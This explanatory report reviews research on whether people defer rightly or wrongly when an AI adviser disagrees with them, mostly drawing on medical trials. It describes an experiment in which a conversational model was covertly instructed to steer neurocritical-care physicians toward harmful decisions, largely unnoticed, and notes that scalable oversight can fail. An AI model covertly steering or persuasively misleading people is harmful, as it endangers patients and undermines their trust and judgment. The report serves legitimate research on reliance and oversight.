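# Who wins when a persuasive AI model and a knowledgeable human disagree

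## What does it mean to win a disagreement with a model, and how is it measured?

AI models advise people on diagnoses, legal questions, forecasts and other decisions. Sometimes the person has already reached a different answer, and only one decision can be made. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety study whose answer prevails and how often the prevailing answer is correct. These questions need separate measurements because a model that argues fluently may win most of its disagreements whether or not it is right.

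Scientific American reports a case from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where Adam Hart has worked as a nurse for 14 years. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for intravenous fluids right away. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that a large routine infusion could end up in her lungs. According to the longer text of the story in the AI Incident Database, the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because the hospital's AI had generated a sepsis alert.

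The system's alert concerned an infection, while Hart objected to the treatment that the alert set off, so they were answering slightly different questions. This is common in disagreements at work. To measure a disagreement, researchers need a decision on which the person's own answer differs from the model's, preferably one where somebody can later establish the truth. This report calls such a decision a disagreement case.

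### Who has the last word

In the simplest arrangement, the person who disagrees with the model makes the final decision. A doctor who consults a diagnostic model usually has this role, and the model wins if the doctor changes their mind.

In other disagreements a third party decides, as the charge nurse did in Hart's case. The outcome then depends on whom the third party believes, and that person may know less about the patient than the objecting nurse. A third party also decides in debate, a procedure in which two models argue for different answers before a judge.

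The remaining possibility is that a formula or rule decides, so nobody has to be persuaded. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes an example. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, received a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not taken her patient's leukemia into account. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection. A less blunt rule could average two risk estimates or take a majority vote among several models and a clinician.

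Real institutions mix these arrangements. Beebe's rule allowed exceptions through a physician, and Hart's charge nurse was relying on a protocol. A reconciliation procedure is the fixed set of steps that turns a disagreement between a person and a model into one decision. We can ask how often any such procedure, mixed or not, ends with the right answer.

### The adviser experiment

Most measurements cover cases where the person decides, and most of these use a design that psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again.

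Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, ran a typical version with 87 students at the University of Osaka. Each student read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some, an early language model had written others, and the rest began with human text and continued with machine text. For each article, the student estimated the percentage written by a human, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or a fellow student, and gave a second estimate. Accurate estimates earned more money.

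The usual summary of such data is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the adviser as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A student who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60 has covered half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is negative if the student moves away from the advice. It is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because there is no distance to cover, and Fu and Hanaki dropped 116 responses for that reason.

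Students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.59 and fellow students' advice 0.33. The advice was almost equally accurate, averaging 0.721 for ChatGPT and 0.719 for the students on a scale where 1 is perfect. In further sessions in 2025, participants gave linguistics experts' advice a weight of 0.55 and ChatGPT's 0.51, although the experts' estimates averaged only about 0.69 for accuracy. The experts had not been paid for accuracy, but participants did not know that. The weight of advice measures an adviser's influence, which in these sessions matched the adviser's label much more closely than the adviser's accuracy.

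The figure also depends on how researchers calculate it. Someone who moves from 50 to 55 after seeing advice of 51 scores a weight of 5, so a few tiny gaps between first estimate and advice can distort an average. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, after excluding gaps below five units and truncating every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. A pooled estimate, which gives more influence to rounds with large gaps, put the human expert at 0.55, so small differences in weight between studies probably mean little.

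When a question has a yes-or-no answer, people cannot move partway toward the model's answer, so researchers count how often they switch to it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this measure alongside weight of advice. Like weight of advice, the switching rate does not show whether the person was right to rely on the model. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point about both switching and agreement rates in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Asking people how much they trust the model does not show whether their reliance was right either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the ratings of participants who received no feedback somewhat reflected the adviser's quality, but their reliance did not vary with it.

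### Giving way rightly and wrongly

What these measures lack is the truth. Once it is available, every case falls into one of four combinations.

| Person's first answer | Model's answer | If the person gives way | If the person holds firm | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No disagreement | No disagreement | both right |
| Right | Wrong | Wrongful deference | Keeps a right answer | *a* |
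| Wrong | Right | Rightful deference | Keeps a wrong answer | *b* |
| Wrong | Wrong | No disagreement on a yes-or-no question | No disagreement on a yes-or-no question | both wrong |

Rightful deference means the person gives up a wrong answer for the model's right one. Its rate, *r*, is the share of the *b* cases in which this happens. Wrongful deference means the person gives up a right answer for the model's wrong one, and its rate, *w*, is the share of the *a* cases in which that happens. Discrimination is *r* minus *w*. A discrimination of zero means the person yields equally often whether the model is right or wrong.

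*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced essentially this accounting, calling *r* "relative AI reliance" and 1 − *w* "relative self-reliance". It excludes cases where the person and the model agree, because if both say "fake", nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model. It also requires recording the person's first answer. Without that, nobody can tell whether a person who made a wrong final decision was talked out of the right answer by the model or would have been wrong anyway.

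Many workplaces never record that first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the recommendation often arrives with the task, and that stating an answer first may itself anchor people to it. Hart heard about the sepsis flag before he examined the woman. Adviser experiments therefore measure these rates in a somewhat artificial situation, though it is hard to see how else to observe someone changing their mind.

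The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why both rates matter. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier, and chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the advice yielded in 29.6% of the cases where they should have and 28.1% of the cases where they should not, so their discrimination was about 1.5 percentage points. Their accuracy fell slightly after advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% of cases in which these participants kept a right answer against wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. But the participants also kept a wrong answer against right advice 70% of the time, which looks like stubbornness rather than insight. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the classifier, yielded in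 38.9% of the cases where they should have and 30.6% where they should not, so their discrimination was about 8 points. The whole gain came from more rightful deference, since wrongful deference was slightly higher than in the first group.

Some researchers divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) does this in a two-stage study of advice from language models. A ratio doesn't show how often people followed the advice. Someone who yields in 80% of the *b* cases and 30% of the *a* cases has the same ratio as someone who yields in 8% and 3%, but the second person barely benefits from the advice.

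### From deference to accuracy

The two rates, together with the shares in the table, determine how often the person and the model end up right as a team. Assume that the person never abandons an answer on which both agree. The team is then right in every case where both were right, in the *a* cases where the person holds firm, and in the *b* cases where the person yields:

team accuracy = (both right) + *a*(1 − *w*) + *b*·*r*

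The person's own accuracy is (both right) + *a*, so the same formula can be written as that accuracy plus *b*·*r* minus *a*·*w*. Advice helps when the person defers rightly more often than wrongly. To beat the model, which is harder, the person must hold on to more right answers, *a*(1 − *w*), than wrong ones, *b*(1 − *r*).

In this example, a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model answers 90% correctly. Their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong on questions the person gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. Only the person is right on 8 (*a*), only the model is right on 18 (*b*), and both are wrong on 2. The table below gives the team's accuracy for several ways of yielding, and for a better model discussed later.

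| Yields when the model is right (*r*) | Yields when the model is wrong (*w*) | Team accuracy, 90% model | Team accuracy, 98% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 70% | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| 80% | 30% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 89.5% | 97.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 98.0% |

With the 90% model, a person who yields in 70% of both kinds of disagreement raises the team's accuracy to 87%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. Someone who yields in 80% of the *b* cases and 30% of the *a* cases raises it to 92%, which is better than either alone. If the model then becomes so persuasive that the person yields in 95% of both, accuracy drops to 89.5%. When a person yields at the same rate in both kinds of disagreement, more persuasion moves the team towards the model's own accuracy but never past it. In this example, each extra percentage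 point of such yielding adds a tenth of a point, from 80% when the person never yields to 90% when the person always does.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove the related result that a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones does no better, on average, than the model. Their calculation is harsher because it counts every recommendation and assumes the person has no knowledge of their own. On yes-or-no questions, such a person who follows a 70% accurate model 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time, because most of their random overrides turn a right answer into a wrong one.

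Final accuracy alone can also conceal how a team reached its decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two changes to the way a 70% accurate model presents its advice, each of which raises final accuracy from 50% to 60%. Under the first, people cut the share of recommendations they follow from 50% to 30%, and all those they still follow are correct. Under the second, they raise that share to 90%, and every remaining override is a mistake. The two changes look equal on accuracy, but they would lead to very different results if the model got worse.

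*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's performance with the best possible result from combining the information in their own predictions and the AI's. In the example, someone who knows only the two answers and the two track records does best by following the model every time, which gives 90% accuracy. The 92% team's extra two points must come from information about the particular case, such as how sure each side is or a catheter below a collarbone.

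### When the model gets better

Suppose a new version of the model is right 98% of the time, while the person stays at 80%. Both are now right on 78.4 questions in 100, only the person on 1.6, and only the model on 19.6. Disagreements fall slightly, from 26 in 100 questions to about 21, but the share in which the model is right rises from 69% to 92%.

Correct human objections are five times rarer with the 98% model than with the 90% model, and any given objection is less likely to be right. Suppose a person yields in 80% of the *b* cases and 30% of the *a* cases. With the 90% model, this person is right 61% of the time when they hold out to the end (5.6 cases against 3.6). With the 98% model, the same habits make them right only 22% of the time. A third party who knew only these frequencies should have sided with the holdout before but should overrule them now. The person's discrimination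 is still 50 points, but the team's accuracy, 95.2%, is now lower than the model's would be alone.

For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues derive a limit on how often a person can override a model before accuracy must fall below the model's own. A 98% accurate model makes two mistakes in 100 decisions. Someone who overrides it four times can at best fix both mistakes and spoil two right answers, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Any more overrides guarantee a loss. For a 90% accurate model, the break-even point is 20 overrides in 100.

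The person's knowledge still matters. If the person's errors are independent of the model's, the person starts out right on 1.6 of the new model's 2 errors, the same four-fifths as before. Perfect discrimination between correct and mistaken objections would bring the team to 99.6%, but the person now has about twelve times as many mistaken objections as correct ones.

### Shared errors and many possible answers

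A person's errors and a model's are probably not independent. Cases that are hard for people are often hard for models, and a person who works with a model may pick up its habits. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people tell colds, influenza and dengue apart. They noticed that repeated exposure to the AI's diagnoses could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice on a case.

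Suppose that the 80% person and the 90% model are both wrong on the same 6 questions in 100 instead of 2. Both are then right on 76, *a* falls to 4 and *b* falls to 14. The person who reached 92% under independence now reaches 90%, the same as the model, and even perfect discrimination would give only 94%. The final accuracy of someone with zero discrimination doesn't change, because the gap between *b* and *a* always equals the gap between the two accuracies.

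Shared errors also make agreement less reliable. When the two parties agree, they are right 97% of the time if their errors are independent and 93% of the time in the correlated example. No procedure for settling disagreements can catch the additional errors, because both parties give the same wrong answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make the same point about panels of AI advisers in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. A user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right, and advisers who make similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

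Agreement is more reliable when a question has more than two possible answers. If there are five options and mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong ones, the independent 80% person and 90% model rarely make the same mistake, and their agreement is right more than 99% of the time. But they can now also disagree when both are wrong. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the person gains nothing by yielding in these cases. The best outcome is that the dispute leads the person to a third, correct answer, and the team-accuracy formula needs an extra term for such discoveries. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because, they argue, they reflect collaboration rather than reliance. With numerical estimates, *r* and *w* need a looser definition because, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* observes, a person can gain by moving to advice that is wrong but closer than their own first guess.

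The problem matters for training AI as well as using it, because developers want human judgments to steer models that know more than the judges do. Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker models use to supervise more capable models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias* that a supervisor who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest may outperform either party working alone, but provides no meaningful oversight as the model's abilities grow.

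## How often do experts give way, rightly and wrongly?

Most trials in which professionals receive a model's advice come from medicine. Few report the two deference rates. They usually give the accuracy of doctors' final answers with right advice, wrong advice or no advice, so readers can only estimate the rates. Many trials use planted errors, which are wrong answers that researchers deliberately put into the model's output to see whether people catch them.

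### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports the results by experience. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8%, and very experienced readers 45.5%, so even the most experienced group got most of these images wrong. The radiologists never rated images without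 a suggestion, so the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones.

A smaller eye-tracking experiment in the same review includes the missing baseline. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. A reader who passes over an image because the software marked nothing may not notice that there was anything to disagree about.

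Neither experiment shows how much harm to expect in a clinic, where software errs far less often. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The gains in detection outweighed any wrongful deference to the AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. Heat maps showing what the model had relied on in the X-ray were supposed to expose the bias, but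 accuracy with them was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

Language models supply an argument along with the answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested the models' effect on 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases, and for each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, their usual references, or both. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put a serious error into three of the six. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set.

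These averages understate the effect, because half of the cases in the flawed set contained no error. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group given the flawed set. If the whole drop came from the three flawed cases, physicians got about 62% of those right. Some of these correct diagnoses probably came from doctors who never saw the error, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it were not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

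A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians trained in AI use recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw a note on the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case that combined ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Because both groups received the planted errors, it is unclear how much of the loss from those errors the warnings recovered.

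The doctors in these trials had medical knowledge to weigh against the advice, but those in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) had only the results of their own decisions. Across two online experiments, 223 doctors decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An "AI" had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. After every decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered.

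The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each label. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| The drug | AI's label | Patients treated | Doctors' rating | Correct rating |
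|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works equally well for all | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Works equally well for all | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the label also kept doctors from seeing evidence against it. A doctor who treated 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients saw only three untreated ones, too few for a comparison. But that can't be the whole explanation, because with the useless drug, doctors left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still rated the drug at 47. Vinas and colleagues concede that trusting the label may have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to doubt the system. Their result is better evidence about how people learn from outcomes than about whether doctors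 give up what they already know.

### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output while neglecting evidence against it. Qazi and colleagues found that doctors were less accurate after wrong advice from ChatGPT, but Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this automation bias. They argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so the fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with automation.

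The trial cannot settle this, because both of its groups took their advice from ChatGPT. Another group would have to receive the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. If that group's scores fell just as far, attributing the advice to a machine would explain none of the effect. Sánchez describes an experiment with this control, in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Vinas and colleagues also found their pattern in an earlier study of laypeople, in which they did not present the labels as the work of an AI.

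The evidence on the label favours the objection. But a control that keeps the text constant also removes a possible difference between models and colleagues, which is how well they argue for a wrong answer. A colleague who is wrong may hesitate or give weak reasons, while a language model can write an articulate case for almost any diagnosis. Testing this difference would require another group that receives wrong advice written by human colleagues. Even if the objection is entirely right, the harm to patients is no smaller, and hospitals should also worry about wrong advice from people.

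### Two results that seem to conflict

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (October 2026), reported the largest effect of wrong advice on specialists so far. The researchers recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized real cases while conversing with an AI model. Without telling the physicians, the researchers instructed the model to steer each of them towards correct options in one setting and harmful options in another. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

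Across 2,485 decisions, physicians chose the harmful option 2% of the time in the helpful setting and 49% in the harmful one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. In the harmful setting, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of those 190 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. Clinical experience gave no clear protection against making harmful decisions.

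The physicians did not first decide alone, so these figures don't measure how often they wrongly gave way to the model. Some of the fall from 83% to 25% came from losing good advice. The physicians also seem to have differed in how easily the model swayed them. If the decisions split evenly between the settings, each physician made five or six in the harmful setting. If each of those decisions had carried the same 49% risk of harm, only about six physicians would have avoided harm every time, but 35 did. Decisions within a case depend on each other, which could also explain the difference, so it is hard to say whether these 35 had a skill that the others lacked.

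In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring conclusion about physicians. Their study, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, consists of two experiments with different tasks. In one, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier classified each photograph too, and was correct on 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the classifier's answer and confidence, while others also saw a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

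With written explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the classifier was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the verdict alone, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6 points in the same two cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that fluent explanations make people follow the AI more, whether or not it is right.

People started out right on about 70% of the images, so they had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The larger fall therefore doesn't show that they yielded more readily to wrong advice. If that 70% applied equally to the images the classifier got right and wrong, people with written explanations yielded in about 44% of the cases where they should have and 30% of the cases where they should not. With the bare verdict, the rates were about 28% and 21%. On this estimate, the explanations increased both kinds of deference,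 and discrimination, the gap between the two rates, rose from about 7 points to 14. If people on their own got only half of the classifier's failures right, the gap with explanations drops to about 9 points. Either way, the explanations seem to have given people a little information about whether the classifier was right, while doing a lot to persuade them whether it was right or not.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. A different classifier was right about 80% of the time. The physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases when working alone and in 33% with the classifier. When the classifier was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, with or without a written explanation. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu thinks a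 clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

The table below compares this result with others in which doctors received wrong advice. It includes a 2021 pilot study of 50 general practitioners, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*.

| Doctors | Form of the advice | Origin of the errors | Accuracy with wrong advice | Comparison |
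|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians (Xu) | Verdict, sometimes with an explanation | The classifier's own mistakes | Almost unchanged | 11.5% alone, over all cases |
| General practitioners (2021 pilot) | Verdict of a fictitious AI | Researchers | Down 24 points | The same doctors alone |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Rating only | Researchers | 45.5% | 82.3% with right advice |
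| AI-trained physicians (Qazi) | Optional written recommendation | Researchers, in half of the cases | 76.1% over all cases | 90.5% with unaltered advice |
| Neurocritical care physicians (Barrit) | Conversation | Model under instructions to steer | 25% | 83% with the helpful setting |

In the study by Xu and colleagues, the physicians' accuracy held steady in large part because the cases were hard. They were right about one time in nine, so they had few correct answers to give up, and swapping a wrong guess for the classifier's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their accuracy. The general practitioners in the 2021 pilot also judged skin lesions, but they had more correct answers to lose. On everyday cases, they were right 73.6% of the time alone and 86.8% with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, their correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and their confidence rose by 5.7.

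Xu and colleagues tried to account for difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who looked more deferential than the physicians. But the researchers counted participants as deferential if all their correct answers were on images the classifier also got right. This would include a student who ignored the classifier but could not recognise the two or three diseases it got wrong. The difference between the groups therefore at least partly reflects the physicians' greater knowledge of dermatology.

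The physicians may also have resisted the classifier rather indiscriminately. Assuming again that their unaided accuracy was the same throughout, they moved its diagnosis to the top of their list in only about 30% of the cases where it was right and they were not. They were more willing to include it somewhere among their three answers, which contained the correct diagnosis in 16.1% of cases without the classifier and about 60% with it. Many physicians apparently kept their own diagnosis at the top and wrote the classifier's underneath, which they could do without penalty because the task allowed three answers. Treatment decisions like those in the neurocritical care experiment don't allow this compromise.

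Dialogue may well have contributed to the difference by making the neurocritical care result worse, since a model in conversation can respond to a doctor's doubts. But the effect can be large without dialogue. The radiologists in the mammography experiment lost most of their accuracy after seeing only a suggested rating.

Deliberate steering is harder to assess. When a classifier errs by accident, a person may be able to see that something is off. Xu and colleagues found that their classifier did poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image, and that people often did better on these images. Someone who errs on purpose can choose an error that looks plausible. Barrit and colleagues compared steering towards harm with steering towards the right answer but did not test a model that was merely mistaken, so it is unknown how much of the 49% came from the steering and how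 much from the advice simply being wrong.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, provide some evidence of how an AI's ordinary mistakes affect doctors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The matches with hidden suggestions indicate that around two-thirds of the matching errors with visible suggestions would have occurred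 anyway, because the doctor and the assistant were making the same mistake.

Whether experts can check the advice might also matter. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where doctors can check it with little effort, for example by looking again at a spot the software marked on a scan. Checking a proposed diagnosis in a complicated case takes nearly as much thought as making one. Sánchez's suggestion is plausible and would fit the large effect in neurocritical care. But being able to check is clearly not enough. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, and the physicians in Pakistan had their usual references and more than 12 minutes per case.

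The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Physicians in the dermatology experiment had little opportunity to be talked out of a right answer, while the neurocritical care experiment gave a model ample opportunity to lead them to a harmful one. In every trial here where doctors had right answers to lose, they gave up a substantial share of them. Experience reduced these losses in mammography but did not eliminate them. The trials do not show how much dialogue and intent each contributed. To measure these contributions, researchers would have to record each doctor's own answer first and then vary, on the same cases, whether the model converses and whether its errors are accidental or deliberate.

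### Doctors who override right advice

Doctors also hold on to wrong answers when the model is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem. In the study, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them using only conventional references and half also using GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

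The trial did not record whether the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. They may have asked poor questions, or stopped asking once they had an idea of their own, in which case no disagreement would have come up. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 50 physicians with a design closer to the adviser experiment. The physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions. They then saw a prepared GPT-4 response for two of the questions, could question the model themselves for the other two, and could change their answers afterward. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

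These physicians were not especially stubborn, and most of the gain came on a question for which everyone received the same prepared response. Part of the problem in the 2024 trial may therefore have been that the model's right answers never reached the doctors in a usable form. But the chest pain study covers a single case, and its advice was generally good, so it provides some evidence about rightful deference without testing whether the same doctors would have resisted a mistake.

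*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024), part of a published exchange about doctors and explainable AI, gives a more direct count. It covers 359 cases in which the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right. After seeing the AI's answer, the physicians still ended up wrong in 170 of these cases, so they rightly deferred 53% of the time. When the AI also explained its answer, they ended up wrong in 160 cases, ten fewer, and rightly deferred 55% of the time.

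According to the same exchange, the doctors who performed best on their own made 26 wrong diagnoses without AI and 38 with it. This fits the team-accuracy formula, in which doctors who are better on their own can lose more accuracy by wrongly deferring to the AI.

Radiologists can fail to benefit from good AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The predictions were good enough to help too, but did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction less weight relative to their own judgment than an ideal reasoner would. They also treated the two as independent evidence, though both came from the same X-ray. As a result, they revised their judgments too little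 when the AI disagreed and became too confident when it agreed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

The pattern extends well beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams tended to outperform the human when the human was the better partner, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong.

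Some combinations can still succeed despite these averages. In the simulated Spanish consultations, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's three answers 62.3% of the time without the assistant and 74.6% with it, even though the doctors may also have adopted some of its mistakes. The doctors did not have to think of asking for suggestions, because the assistant offered them during the conversation. However, the comparison group had no references, which makes the assistant look more useful than it would in an ordinary practice.

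There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations the chatbot had prepared, and did hardly better than chance. They take this as evidence that the doctors did not simply copy its assessments. That is mildly reassuring, but the notes could also look the same because the doctors ignored the chatbot or would have agreed with it anyway. A clinic would have to record what doctors thought before they saw the chatbot's assessment to distinguish these possibilities.

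Long use of AI may also weaken the judgement doctors form before they see its advice. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to detect polyps. Experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and no other study in the review tested for this kind of decline. If the decline is real, doctors who work with AI will less often have a correct answer of their own to defend when the software is wrong.

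## What makes people side with the model, apart from its being right?

When people cannot check an answer directly, they decide whether to believe it using what psychologists call cues, such as how clear the answer is, how sure the adviser sounds and who the adviser is. Relying on a cue makes sense if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. A doctor who defers to a colleague with a better track record is using a good cue. But a cue that is equally common with right and wrong answers makes people defer more to both and doesn't help them tell the two apart.

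### Ease of reading and a ready answer

People tend to treat the ease of taking in information, called processing fluency, as a sign that the information is true. They notice the ease but not always its source. In experiments that changed only the ease, people were somewhat more likely to believe a statement if it stood out clearly from its background or if they had seen it before. The habit makes some sense with human speakers, because people who know a subject often explain it more clearly than people who are bluffing. But a language model writes clear prose whether or not its answer is correct, so its clarity is a much weaker sign that it is right.

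Some research on chatbots fits this account. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an experiment in which people judged information more credible, and were worse at detecting its inaccuracies, when it appeared in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. It also cites another experiment in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". But a conversation differs from an article in more than ease of reading, so fluency may be only part of the explanation.

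The strongest effects of a ready answer appear in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also consult an AI model, which the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

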